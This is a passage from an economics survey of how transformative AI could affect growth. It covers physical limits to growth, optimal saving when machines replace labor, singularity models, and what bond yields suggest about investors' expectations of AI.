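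Much greater speed would be difficult because making materials takes energy, and the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum. The possible exception is advanced nanotechnology that does everything locally, without long transmission lines. The series does not rule out doubling times of several days for such technology. Davidson notes that bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, so complex systems can replicate quickly, although bacteria do not need to build energy infrastructure.

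The 16-day figure is much less secure than the estimates for current technology. It relies on a type of solar cell that no company makes at scale, and it covers only energy. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains, and the series does not estimate how fast those could expand. Still, both sets of estimates support the claim that the growth rate cannot rise forever, and both put the ceiling far above any rate that a large economy has sustained.

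### Heat, sunlight and the speed of light

Exponential growth uses up even enormous reserves quickly. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could grow before reaching various physical limits. If energy use grows at a constant rate r and can rise by a factor of M, it can keep growing for ln(M)/r years. A limit a thousand times as high therefore adds only 6.9/r years, or 230 years at 3% growth. The next table uses their figures and extends them to growth of 30% a year.

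| Limit | Possible rise in energy use | Years at 1% growth | At 3% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8,600-fold | 910 | 300 | 61 | 30 |
| Waste heat warms Earth to 100°C | 22,000-fold | 1,000 | 330 | 67 | 33 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion-fold | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 | 102 |
| Expansion at the speed of light | Depends on growth rate | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 | 111 |

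The second row follows because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A hotter Earth radiates more, so extra heat raises its temperature until it loses as much heat as it gains. Fusion and fossil fuels add heat that Earth would not otherwise have received. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that energy use growing about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from a star or from the planet itself.

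Heat would become a problem long before the oceans boiled. By the same radiation law, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Energy use would have to rise 60-fold to produce that much heat, which would take 14 years at 30% annual growth. An economy growing that fast would soon have to become much more efficient, block some sunlight or move its industry into space.

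Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that AI could bring these limits within decades, since its electricity use has recently grown about 15% a year. They are extrapolating from a small base, as by their figures AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024. They also list several reasons why its growth might slow, including higher energy prices and more efficient computing. The table is better read as a calculation of what any sustained growth rate would imply than as a forecast.

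Expansion into space raises the limits but cannot support exponential growth forever. A civilization spreading in all directions at the speed of light reaches a volume proportional to t³ after t years. If stars are evenly spread, its energy supply is also proportional to t³, so it grows at a rate of 3/t. That rate is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% after a millennium.

Adding this to the fixed-factor model shows why a falling growth rate is different from an end to growth. If W grows at rate 3/t, long-run output growth becomes approximately

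g/(1−α) + 3/t.

Once technology stops improving, the first term is zero. Output keeps rising in proportion to t³, without limit in the model, but its growth rate falls toward zero.

### Growth without more matter and energy

Output measures the value of what people produce, not its weight or the energy that went into it. A better medicine need not use more material than a worse one. So output can keep growing after resource use levels off, and the resource-saving technology Z already represents this possibility.

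Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical limits would allow enough computation on Earth for about 10^17 virtual workers, around ten million times the human population. If each worker also used as much energy as an average person does today, the possible increase would be only 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Much of the remaining potential growth may therefore come from doing more with each unit of energy.

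Efficiency has limits too. The Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each irreversible step of a computation, and the Bekenstein bound restricts how much information a region of a given size and energy can hold. A region that can hold only a finite amount of information has only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements, so one of them must be the best or tied for best. A civilization confined to such a region would therefore have a highest attainable level of wellbeing at any one time, much like the upper limit that Ramsey assumed and called Bliss.

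This is a strong argument against endless exponential growth in value, but it assumes that wellbeing is a matter of physical arrangements, and it does not show how high the limit is. The time scale matters more for practical purposes. Growth of 1% a year for 10,000 years would multiply output by about 10^43, and it is hard to imagine what could make the same resources that much more valuable. Growth of 30% a year for 20 years would multiply output by 190, which is less than the ratio of the solar energy that reaches Earth to the energy people use today.

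## How much to save once capital can replace labor

Saving more raises long-run growth in an AK economy, where machines can do all the work, but not in the Solow model. Growth in an AK economy equals sA − δ, where s is the gross saving rate. Most of the earlier examples held s at 20%, but people in such an economy could have good reason to save much more.

### The best saving rate in an AK economy

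Suppose output is Y = AK, the population is constant, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year. One more unit of capital always adds A to output, however much capital there already is, so the net return r is fixed at A − δ. The Keynes–Ramsey rule then gives a constant growth rate for consumption:

g = (A − δ − ρ)/η.

On the best plan, capital grows at the same rate, so that people neither run out of it nor accumulate more than they ever use. Growth at rate g takes gross investment of (g + δ)K out of output of AK, so the best gross saving rate is

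s = (g + δ)/A.

The next table uses A = 0.30, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01. This value of A is close to the American ratio of output to capital, and it makes the net return 25%.

| η | Growth | Gross saving rate | Net saving rate | Initial consumption per $100 of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 97% | 96% | $1 |
| 2 | 12% | 57% | 48% | $13 |
| 4 | 6% | 37% | 24% | $19 |

If people saved 20% instead, they could start by consuming $24 for each $100 of capital, but growth would be only 1% a year. Someone with η = 2 prefers to start at $13. Consumption under that plan overtakes consumption under the 20% plan in less than six years and is nearly five times as high after 20 years.

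The same person would save far less in an economy that still depends on workers. Suppose capital earns a third of output, output is again $30 for each $100 of capital, and technical progress raises incomes by 2% a year. An additional $100 of capital then yields $10 instead of $30, and the net return is 5% after 5% depreciation. With η = 2 and ρ = 1%, this return satisfies the Keynes–Ramsey rule at 2% growth, and the best gross saving rate is (2% + 5%)/0.30, or 23%. The rate rises to 57% when machines replace workers, even though people are no more patient, because additional capital no longer has diminishing returns.

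Saving may take time to reach its new level. Jensen and Lehmijoki calculate the best path for economies in which workers still matter at first but the return to capital never falls below a floor. In three of their examples the gross saving rate ends up at 25%, falling to that level in one and rising to it in another.

The starting level of consumption matters a lot if people never revise their plan. In the example with η = 2, people who began by consuming 1% too much and then raised consumption by the prescribed 12% a year would run out of capital after about 35 years. If they began 1% too low, they would consume 1% less than they could have at every date. Jensen and Lehmijoki find larger long-run losses from saving too much when the return to capital is still falling. In their main example, consumption that starts 0.001–0.005% below the best path ends up about 50% below it after a hundred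 years. Small errors are less dangerous in practice because savers can correct them.

### Why better machines hardly change the saving rate

The net saving rate in an AK economy is growth divided by the net return, or

g/r = (1/η)(1 − ρ/r).

As the return r rises, ρ/r shrinks and the net saving rate approaches 1/η. With η = 2 and ρ = 1%, the saving rate is 40% when the return is 5%, 48% when the return is 25%, and never more than 50%. Further improvements in machines therefore raise growth almost entirely by raising the return on savings, rather than the share of income people save.

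Keynes's justification of Ramsey's rule explains the limit. When η = 2, the value of consuming c can be written as −1/c, so Bliss is zero and the gap between Bliss and present wellbeing is 1/c. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/c². The amount saved times 1/c² must equal 1/c, so people save as much as they consume, which is half their net income, whatever the interest rate. A positive ρ makes them save a little less.

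The value of η is therefore crucial. Jensen and Lehmijoki cite a 1988 estimate by Robert Hall that puts the elasticity of intertemporal substitution between 0.1 and 0.4, which means that η is between 2.5 and 10. The net saving rate could then never exceed 40% if η is 2.5, or 10% if η is 10. With A at 0.30, the best growth rate would be between 2.4% and 9.6%. If A were about 1.5, as Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the cost of an AI worker implies, the best growth rate would be between 14% and 58%. Even then, people would choose explosive growth only if η were below about 5.

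### When no best plan exists

The formulas fail when η is too low. With η = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the rule gives growth of 48% a year, which would require a gross saving rate of 177%.

To see what has gone wrong, write the value of consumption as c^(1−η)/(1−η). When consumption grows at rate g, this value changes at rate (1 − η)g, while discounting reduces its weight at rate ρ. The sum over an endless future is finite only if

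ρ > (1 − η)g.

At η = 0.5, the right-hand side is 24%, far above the time preference ρ of 1%. Raising ρ also lowers g, so ρ would have to exceed 12.5% for a best plan to exist.

With ρ at 1%, any constant gross saving rate above about 23% makes total wellbeing infinite, but no plan is best, because for every plan there is a better one that postpones more consumption. Saving 80% of output instead of 50% lowers consumption for the first ten years and raises it ever after. Saving 90% eventually does better still, but if people save 100%, nobody ever consumes anything.

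If η is above 1, (1 − η)g is negative and the condition holds even without discounting. If η is 1, any positive ρ is enough. If machines improve without limit, growth eventually exceeds any fixed rate of time preference, so no best plan exists for any constant η below 1.

Ramsey's Bliss avoids the problem because the total shortfall from it can be finite even if total wellbeing is not. Wellbeing has an upper limit when η is constant and above 1, but not when η is constant at 0.5, so using Bliss in the second case means assuming that people value high consumption differently than that value implies.

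The overtaking criterion changes how plans are compared without changing people's preferences. As Hosoya (2019) explains in *On the Euler Equation and the Transversality Condition of Overtaking Optimal Solution*, if two plans both have infinite total wellbeing, their totals rank them as equally good, even when one gives people more consumption at every date. The overtaking criterion instead compares the totals accumulated up to each date and prefers a plan whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The Keynes–Ramsey rule still applies to the best plan as long as capital and consumption stay positive.

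The criterion can rank plans that ordinary addition cannot, but there may still be no best plan. In the example with η = 0.5, each plan's running total eventually falls behind that of some plan that saves more.

### A best plan that reaches infinite output

Infinite output raises a different problem from infinite total wellbeing. In *Optimum Saving with Economies of Scale*, Dixit, Mirrlees and Stern (1975) studied an economy in which the best plan can lead to a singularity. They were interested in investments that need a large initial outlay, such as founding a new town.

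The basic model of Dixit and colleagues has one good and no workers. An investment of size x adds a permanent flow of output, but very small investments add almost nothing. People therefore store part of their output until they have enough for a large investment, then start again. Dixit and colleagues weigh future and present wellbeing equally and compare plans by the overtaking criterion. Consumption stays constant between investments, since people gain nothing from making it uneven.

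If people produce y a year and consume c, an investment of size x takes x/(y − c) years to save for. Saving more shortens the wait but leaves less to consume during it. When η is constant and above 1, it is best to save a share 1/η of output, as in the AK economy without discounting.

In the special case that leads to a singularity, an investment of size x raises output by bx^m, with m above 1, so larger investments add more output per unit invested. Dixit and colleagues find that each investment on the optimal path raises output by the same percentage. A richer economy can save for the next investment more quickly, so the time between investments shrinks.

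For example, if m = 2 and η = 2, the equations imply that people should save half of output and wait to make each investment until it can raise output by 72%. Each wait is about 76% as long as the one before. If the first lasts 10 years, the next three last 7.6, 5.8 and 4.4 years, and the infinite series of waits adds up to about 42 years, at which point output is infinite.

A best plan can still exist because the value people get from consumption has a finite limit. Dixit and colleagues prove that one exists under general conditions. The output from an investment must increase continuously with its size, and the value of consumption must rise toward an upper limit, with each additional unit worth less than the last. From any starting output, at least one plan must keep the total shortfall from that limit finite. Investing too soon must always be a mistake, which rules out an endless series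 of tiny investments. If the best plan reaches infinite output at a finite date, consumption is infinite afterward and the shortfall is zero.

Conversely, the AK economy with η = 0.5 has finite output at every date but no best plan. Whether people can choose sensibly between such futures depends on how they value very high consumption, not on whether output has a singularity.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that with persistent increasing returns to capital alone, the economy "could, and should, explode." They also advise caution about any production function that gives infinite output in finite time. They prove that such an explosion cannot happen if output per unit of investment has an upper limit or, in the version of their model with a fixed labor force, if capital alone does not have increasing returns. Their conclusion that the economy should explode is therefore relevant to transformative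 AI only if automation gives capital alone increasing returns, for instance by automating research.

Dixit and colleagues' conclusion also depends on not discounting the future. They suspect that people who did discount it would eventually stop investing. That seems right when output is low and the wait for the next investment is long. In the explosive case, however, a rich enough economy can double its output after a very short wait, so even impatient people would keep investing. Dixit and colleagues also doubt that a market would follow the best plan, because increasing returns reward each plant manager for building an arbitrarily large plant.

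### How saving sets the date of a singularity

Halving the saving rate doubles the time it takes to save for each investment. If the investments stay the same, it also doubles the time until the singularity.

The same relationship holds when investment is continuous. Suppose output per unit of capital starts at A₀ and rises in proportion to capital raised to some positive power ε. Without depreciation, capital initially grows at rate sA₀, and the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth gives the date

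T = 1/(ε s A₀).

The next table uses A₀ = 0.30 and ε = 0.5, and also shows what happens if 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Gross saving rate | Years to the singularity, no depreciation | With 5% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44 | Never |
| 20% | 33 | 72 |
| 40% | 17 | 22 |
| 80% | 8 | 9 |

Depreciation matters most when saving is low. People have to reinvest 16.7% of output to replace worn-out capital. If they save only 15%, the capital stock shrinks, output per unit of capital falls with it, and growth never starts to accelerate.

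That threshold would disappear if productivity kept rising even without more capital, as it does in the data-driven model of Farboodi and colleagues.

Without discounting or depreciation, the best saving rate in this economy is again 1/η. The singularity then arrives after η/(εA₀) years, which is about 13 years for η = 2 and 27 years for η = 4. People who care more about smooth consumption should still reach the singularity, but later.

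Private investors would reach the singularity later if others received part of the benefit of new capital, as they do when everybody shares the resulting knowledge or data. Suppose each investor receives only the existing output per unit of capital and ignores the effect of investment on everyone else's productivity. With η = 2, investors save a third of output instead of half, and the singularity arrives after 20 years instead of 13.

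### Can people stop the acceleration by saving less?

Trammell and Korinek show that, in their model, falling saving rates cannot keep growth from accelerating as long as η has an upper limit, even though people who expect to be far richer have less need to save. They assume that the productivity of machines, A, rises at a steady rate. Consumption then grows at the rate (A − δ − ρ)/η at each date. If η is large, this rate is low, but it keeps rising with A. A falling saving rate could prevent the rise only if people saved less than the Keynes–Ramsey rule recommends.

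The next table shows how much delay a higher η causes when A starts at 0.30 and rises by 5% a year.

| η | Initial consumption growth | Years until it reaches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 16 |
| 4 | 6% | 29 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 46 |

Trammell and Korinek allow one exception, in which η rises without limit and quickly enough as people get richer. The required speed follows from the same rule. If η doubles whenever consumption doubles, consumption growth eventually settles at the rate at which A improves, which is 5% in this example. If η rises by only 41% with each doubling of consumption, growth settles at 10%. In both cases, consumption ends up growing exponentially instead of double-exponentially. But if η rises only with the logarithm of consumption, growth keeps accelerating, though more slowly than with a constant η.

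The exception requires people to become nearly satiated. If someone's η is 2 today and rises in proportion to their consumption, it would reach 20 once they consumed ten times as much. Consuming another 1% would then reduce the value of an additional unit by about 20%. That is conceivable for the goods people buy now, but new goods could give them further reasons to consume.

A high η keeps growth slow only if nearly everyone has one. Suppose A stays at 0.30 and most people have an η of 10, so their wealth grows by 2.4% a year. A minority with an η of 2 starts with 1% of all capital, and its wealth grows by 12% a year. After 48 years, the minority owns half of the capital, and from then on its saving largely determines how fast the economy grows.

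### When capital income goes to savers

The calculations so far assume that people save optimally over an infinite future, either for themselves or their heirs. Actual saving depends on who receives the income from machines. If workers save nothing and capital owners save half their gross income, the overall saving rate is about 20% when capital's share of income is 39%. As that share approaches 100%, the overall rate rises toward 50%, even if nobody's behavior changes.

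Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, assume that workers save nothing, pointing out that most American wage earners live from paycheck to paycheck. The capital owners in their model follow the Keynes–Ramsey rule, with η = 2. They can invest in robots, which compete with workers, or in traditional capital, which workers and robots both use.

In one simulation, robots become three times as productive, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between robots and workers is 2.5. Investors at first shift money from traditional capital to robots, and wages fall below their starting level for about 20 years. Investment in both kinds of capital eventually raises output by 71% and wages by 24%, while the labor share falls from 61% to 44%. If traditional capital could not expand, output would rise by only 21% and wages would fall by 11%. Much of the gain therefore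 comes from additional saving, not directly from the better robots.

When robots and workers are perfect substitutes, growth never stops, as in the AK economy, but wages in this model remain permanently below their starting level.

### When retirees spend it

The opposite can happen if the owners of capital are mostly retirees who spend what they have. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, use a model in which people live for two periods. Smart machines replace young, unskilled workers and make older, skilled workers more productive. The older generation gains from the better machines, but lower wages leave young people with less to invest in capital and their own skills. The next generation therefore starts with less of both and earns even lower wages. Each new generation may be worse off than the one before, though the decline eventually levels off.

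If people save only out of their wages, growth can stall even when capital is very productive. Suppose young people earn total wages of 100, save 30% of them, and spend everything they own when they are old. Each generation buys its machines out of its wages, so the capital stock can never exceed 30. Even if output is AK plus wages and A is very high, this limit remains, because retirees consume everything the machines earn. If automation then halves wages, the capital stock halves too.

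Trammell and Korinek's argument is limited because new people keep entering the economy with no capital of their own. The Keynes–Ramsey rule can still describe how each person's consumption changes between youth and old age, but high returns make each retiree richer without giving the next generation more to invest.

*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some of its examples, small improvements in robots make people worse off in the long run, while large ones make them better off. The paper also finds that governments can redistribute income between generations so that every generation gains.

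Berg and colleagues object that models in which wage earners do all the saving fit the American economy poorly. The pessimistic result does depend on nearly all owners consuming their capital before they die. In an AK economy with A at 0.30 and 5% depreciation, growth can continue without any saving from wages if owners and their heirs together reinvest more than 16.7% of gross capital income. This threshold falls as capital becomes more productive, reaching 3.3% when A is 1.5.

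### When automation can pay for itself

Continued automation usually costs more than maintaining the existing capital stock. An economy can reach Edhan and Hellman's "breakaway" point only if saving out of the income from capital and artificial labor covers replacing worn-out machines, maintaining AI systems, and automating further tasks.

Suppose output is 100. Workers receive half and save 10% of it, or 5. The owners of capital and artificial labor receive the other half and save 40% of it, or 20. If continued automation costs 25, paying for it takes the savings of both groups. Now suppose more automation reduces output to 98 but raises the owners' share to 65%. The owners then save 25.5, which covers the cost without any contribution from workers.

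The example illustrates one of Edhan and Hellman's main results, that automation can become financially self-sustaining even while it reduces output, because it can move income to people who save more of it. Workers' income in the example falls from 50 to about 34.

Wages need not fall, however. In Edhan and Hellman's main model, adding artificial labor raises workers' income if the elasticity of substitution between artificial and human labor is below 1/α, where α is the share of output that goes to other capital. If α is one-third, the threshold is 3. Berg and colleagues' condition for better robots to reduce wages in the short run gives the same threshold when the elasticity of substitution between traditional capital and the combined work of people and robots is 1.

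Breakaway may also be temporary. Edhan and Hellman assume that automating further tasks becomes more expensive as fewer remain. If the pace of automation is constant, halving the share of tasks left to people doubles its annual cost. If the additional saving from capital and artificial labor doesn't keep up with this cost, the economy will need workers' saving again. The cost need not grow without limit, because the pace can slow as automation nears completion.

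Edhan and Hellman take the saving rate from each kind of income as given when they derive this condition. Whether owners would choose to save enough depends on the return and on how far ahead they plan. In an AK economy, owners who care about their heirs as much as themselves keep adding to their capital whenever the net return exceeds ρ. Owners who expect to spend everything in retirement may not save enough even if the return is very high.

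## Saving and interest rates before the transition

People who expect machines to replace most labor have reasons to save either less or more before it happens. They might save less because they expect to be much richer soon, when an extra dollar will add little to their wellbeing, or because AI might cause human extinction, which would make savings useless. They might save more because they expect capital to earn high returns, because their wages could fall, or because their later income could depend on how much wealth they own when the change comes.

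People's choices about saving and borrowing together affect interest rates. If most people want to spend now and repay later, rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Some economists therefore use interest rates to infer how much growth investors expect.

### The interest rate that expected growth implies

The relevant rate is the real one, after inflation, on loans with no risk of default. If everyone expects consumption to grow at rate g, the Keynes–Ramsey rule gives the rate at which they are willing to lend:

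r = ρ + ηg.

The table uses ρ = 1%.

| η | Interest rate at 2% growth | At 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 3% | 16% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% |

A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today at an interest rate of 3%, but about $1 at 16%. The risk of extinction has the same effect as a higher ρ, so an annual risk of 1% adds about 1 percentage point to the interest rate.

Long-term rates would rise well before growth did, because a 30-year loan covers the years after the change. If η = 1 and everyone were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 15% in ten years, the 30-year rate would rise to 11.7% today. That is the average of ten years at 3% and twenty at 16%.

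### What bond prices suggest about expectations

Real rates were far below that level when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) first made this argument in *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices reflect the available information.) The paper gives a real rate of 1.6% on ten-year American bonds and notes that Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets are badly underestimating it. If markets are wrong, people who recognize this could profit by borrowing at low long-term rates or betting that rates will rise.

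The argument requires real rates to rise with expected growth. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but most had to estimate real rates by subtracting a guess about inflation from ordinary bond yields. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) mainly uses inflation-linked bonds, which show real rates more directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates were followed by higher growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This is weaker evidence than the number of data points suggests, because the periods overlap and the four economies tend to grow together.

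Chow and colleagues also compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth, using surveys that cover 89 countries. For each percentage point that forecasters added to expected long-run growth, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 15% would add about 7 points to real rates. But this is a large extrapolation, since the main results leave out cases where expected growth changed by more than half a point between surveys. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

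Low interest rates are much stronger evidence against such an event being nearly certain than against it being moderately likely. The next table shows how the 30-year rate depends on the probability of each event when η = 1.

| Probability | Rate if growth may jump to 15% in year 10 | Rate if humanity may go extinct within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
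| 80% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 11.7% | Nobody lends |

A 20% chance of either event lowers the bond's price by about a fifth, because the bond keeps nearly all its value in the other 80% of futures. Spread over 30 years, that adds only 0.7 percentage points to the annual rate. The American ten-year real rate rose by more than 2.5 points during 2022, so investors could have put the chance of explosive growth at one in five without anyone being able to see it in bond prices.

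### Why rates might stay low anyway

One possible reason is that the people who expect transformative AI do not trade enough to move bond prices. Chow and colleagues reply that prices can still reflect those expectations if most households are shortsighted, as long as professional investors are not. Those investors have a strong incentive to act, since a 30-year bond that pays all its interest at the end loses about 45% of its value if its yield rises from 3% to 5%. But a bet against bonds pays off only once other investors change their minds, which could take years, and a fund manager who bets too early may lose clients before then. A bet on extinction is even less attractive, because it has to pay off before extinction for the investor to benefit.

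Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes a second objection from Nicholas Decker, who argues that if goods improve greatly in quality while their prices stay the same, a dollar could be worth more in the future than it is now. People would then save more, and rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, although extinction risk would still affect rates. The link with growth would also break if people cared only about how much they consume relative to others, because growth that made everyone richer would not reduce the value of an extra dollar. Historical data suggest that neither effect has fully offset this link so far, but those data come from a period of slow growth.

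Unequal gains are a more serious problem for the argument, because the automation that speeds up growth could also take away people's wages. Suppose savers with η = 2 and ρ = 1% are sure that their consumption will rise tenfold over 15 years. They will lend only at about 32% interest a year. If they see a 10% chance that their consumption will halve, and otherwise expect the tenfold rise, they will lend at 7%. At a 25% chance they will accept 1%, which is less than the 5% they would want with ordinary growth of 2%. Their expected consumption still rises more than sevenfold, but they value extra money most if they end up poor.

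Chow and colleagues point out that risk to individual incomes lowers the interest rate but does not by itself stop the rate from rising with growth. The relationship reverses only if this risk increases along with growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has modeled such a case. In his model, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return on stocks over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

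### Interest rates since ChatGPT

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term US government bond yields fell around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around 17 releases during which users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their median date for general AI earlier. If investors expected AI to make everyone richer, long-term yields should instead rise when AI progresses faster than expected.

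In a simple model where everyone shares the gains, the decline in interest rates would mean that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, these effects would add up to 1.5 and 2.9 points, which is hard to believe. Unequal gains could explain the decline better. AI may also enrich people who save most of what they gain, and their saving pushes rates down. Faster growth could also make American government debt safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default.

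The statistical evidence is moderate. Across all 30 releases, the result remains statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests when Andrews and Farboodi measure yields over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not when they use 30 trading days.

Yields then rose in 2026. By May, the 30-year yield had passed 5% in the United States and 4% in Japan, and was approaching 6% in Britain, according to The Economist's *Investors fear another surge in inflation* (2026). These yields include compensation for inflation, which investors had reason to fear after the war in Iran raised oil prices. If they expected inflation of 2–3%, the American real rate was about 2–3%. Even if they expected no inflation, the real rate would be 5%, less than half of what it would be if investors were certain of 15% growth in ten years.

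AI may have contributed to the rise in interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth, because companies that build data centers compete with other borrowers for the same savings. A Reuters column in May 2026 cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment would total $7.6 trillion over five years. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the investment firm PIMCO argues that AI may instead lower real rates in the medium term because worried people save more. Both effects can occur at once, so real rates are weak evidence about expected growth unless they become extremely high.

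### A contest for future AI labor

An earlier paper by Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion from the one about unequal gains, because everyone in it can prepare for automation by owning more capital. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI replaces all human labor on an uncertain date. The total amount of labor stays the same, but the income from it now goes to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share is proportional to

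(k/K)^λ,

where k is the household's capital on that date and K is the average. If λ = 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labor. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and if λ = 2, it gets 21% more. As λ becomes very large, the richest take nearly everything.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that transformative AI arrives next year. The average household has $100,000 of capital and would receive AI labor worth $300,000. At λ = 1, an additional $1,000 of capital would bring in another $3,000 worth of AI labor. At a 2% chance, the expected gain is $60, which adds 6% to the usual return on capital (ignoring that people value money less once they are richer). Bonds don't bring in AI labor, so nobody will hold them unless they pay about 6 percentage points more than capital's usual return.

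Maresca sets η at 1 and assumes that productivity grows 1.8% a year before the transition and 30% after it. Without the contest (λ = 0), the one-year interest rate is about 3%. At λ = 1, it is 9.85% or 16.34%, depending on which of two forecasts of AI's arrival households believe. The ordinary return on capital falls, however, because households keep accumulating capital to improve their position.

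Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Each household saves more to gain a larger share of AI labor, but because they all do so, nobody's share grows and they all give up consumption. The saving does pay for machines that raise output both before and after the transition, but in the model those machines add too little to justify their cost. Households buy them mainly for the claim on AI labor, the total amount of which is fixed regardless of how much they save.

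Maresca leaves the case where investment produces more AI workers to future research. In that case, competition among households would fund self-replicating capital and could bring the transition forward. It might even correct a tendency to save too little, which can arise when investors receive only part of the benefit from new capital. If households instead competed by buying land or existing shares, they would mostly raise the prices of those assets.

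The assumption that wealth of any kind brings a share of AI labor is also questionable. In an ordinary market, someone who owned a house or a steel mill would still have to buy AI labor at full price. Wealthy people would gain a windfall only if they held the right assets before prices rose or had the political influence to claim a share. Real interest rates have not come near 10–16%, so most savers evidently do not expect such a contest, or at least not soon. Maresca acknowledges that the forecasts come from people who follow AI unusually closely.

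### How a temporary overvaluation can have lasting effects

Saving before the transition can also depend on mistaken optimism. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) shows how investors could overvalue AI and still leave the economy permanently richer.

In the model, workers spend their wages, while the owners of capital become more willing to save as they get richer. When AI capital takes over tasks, more income goes to these owners. Their saving lowers the return they require, which makes a larger capital stock worth maintaining. The economy can therefore settle in either of two lasting states, one with little capital and a higher interest rate, the other with more capital and a lower rate. If the economy is above a threshold between the two, it can continue to the high-capital state without any overvaluation; otherwise it returns to the low-capital state.

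If investors value capital correctly, an economy that starts in the low-capital state stays there. Suppose they instead believe that AI capital earns an additional return, x, that it does not really earn. Asset prices rise, and companies invest more. As disappointing evidence comes in, the belief fades according to

x = x₀/(1 + ht),

where x₀ is the initial belief and h is how quickly investors learn at the start. If the capital stock passes the threshold in time, prices fall but the economy continues to the high-capital state. If investors learn too soon, prices crash and the economy slowly returns to where it began.

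In Caballero's numerical example, which illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate, the threshold is about 11% above the initial capital stock. Investors initially expect an extra return of 5 percentage points. The transition succeeds if this expected extra return takes 20 years to halve, but fails if it takes one year. The next table compares the two lasting states using the example's parameters.

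| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 133 |
| Output | 100 | 111 |
| Wages | 100 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The interest rate rises during the boom because companies want to invest more, then falls below its starting level. Yields may fall when a new AI model appears partly because investors are looking ahead to this later period, when capital is plentiful.

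Capital owners bear the cost of the boom. They consume less while they finance it, earn less than they expected, and then see prices fall. In the model, wages never drop below their starting level, even if the transition fails, as long as companies add enough ordinary equipment alongside AI. But the model leaves out the unemployment and bankruptcies that often follow a crash. The example also limits how much AI capital the economy can use, so output ends up permanently higher but does not grow permanently faster.

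### What follows for a household

A single household cannot change the interest rate, so how much it should save depends on how its own prospects compare with the return the market offers. An example shows how much the assumptions matter. A household divides $100 between spending today and spending in 15 years. It has η = 2 and does not discount later spending merely because it is later. Each dollar it saves grows to G dollars by then, when it will also have W dollars of other income.

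With η = 2, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so it is best to consume √G times as much later as now. The household should therefore save

(100√G − W)/(G + √G),

and a negative answer means that it should borrow.

| What the household expects | Other income later (W) | What $1 saved becomes (G) | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | $135 | $2 | Save $2 |
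| The same, with a 20% chance of extinction | $135 | $2 | Borrow $3 |
| Everyone shares large gains | $1,000 | $2 | Borrow $251 |
| High returns, and wages continue | $135 | $20 | Save $13 |
| High returns, but wages disappear | $0 | $20 | Save $18 |
| Ordinary returns, and wages disappear | $0 | $2 | Save $41 |
| 90% chance of shared gains, 10% chance of no income | $1,000 or $0 | $2 | Save $18 |
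| AI income depends on wealth | $1,000 on average | $2 | Save $8 |

The household that expects shared gains would like to borrow more than it now has, though few lenders would agree. If it also faces a 10% chance of having no other income, it should instead save $18. As in the example with unequal gains, the bad outcome matters most because extra money is worth most then. Extinction is different because savings would be no use to anyone afterward.

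The last row applies Maresca's idea by dividing AI income in proportion to each household's saving. Every household saves $8 and receives $1,000 of AI income, the same amount it would receive if the income were divided equally.

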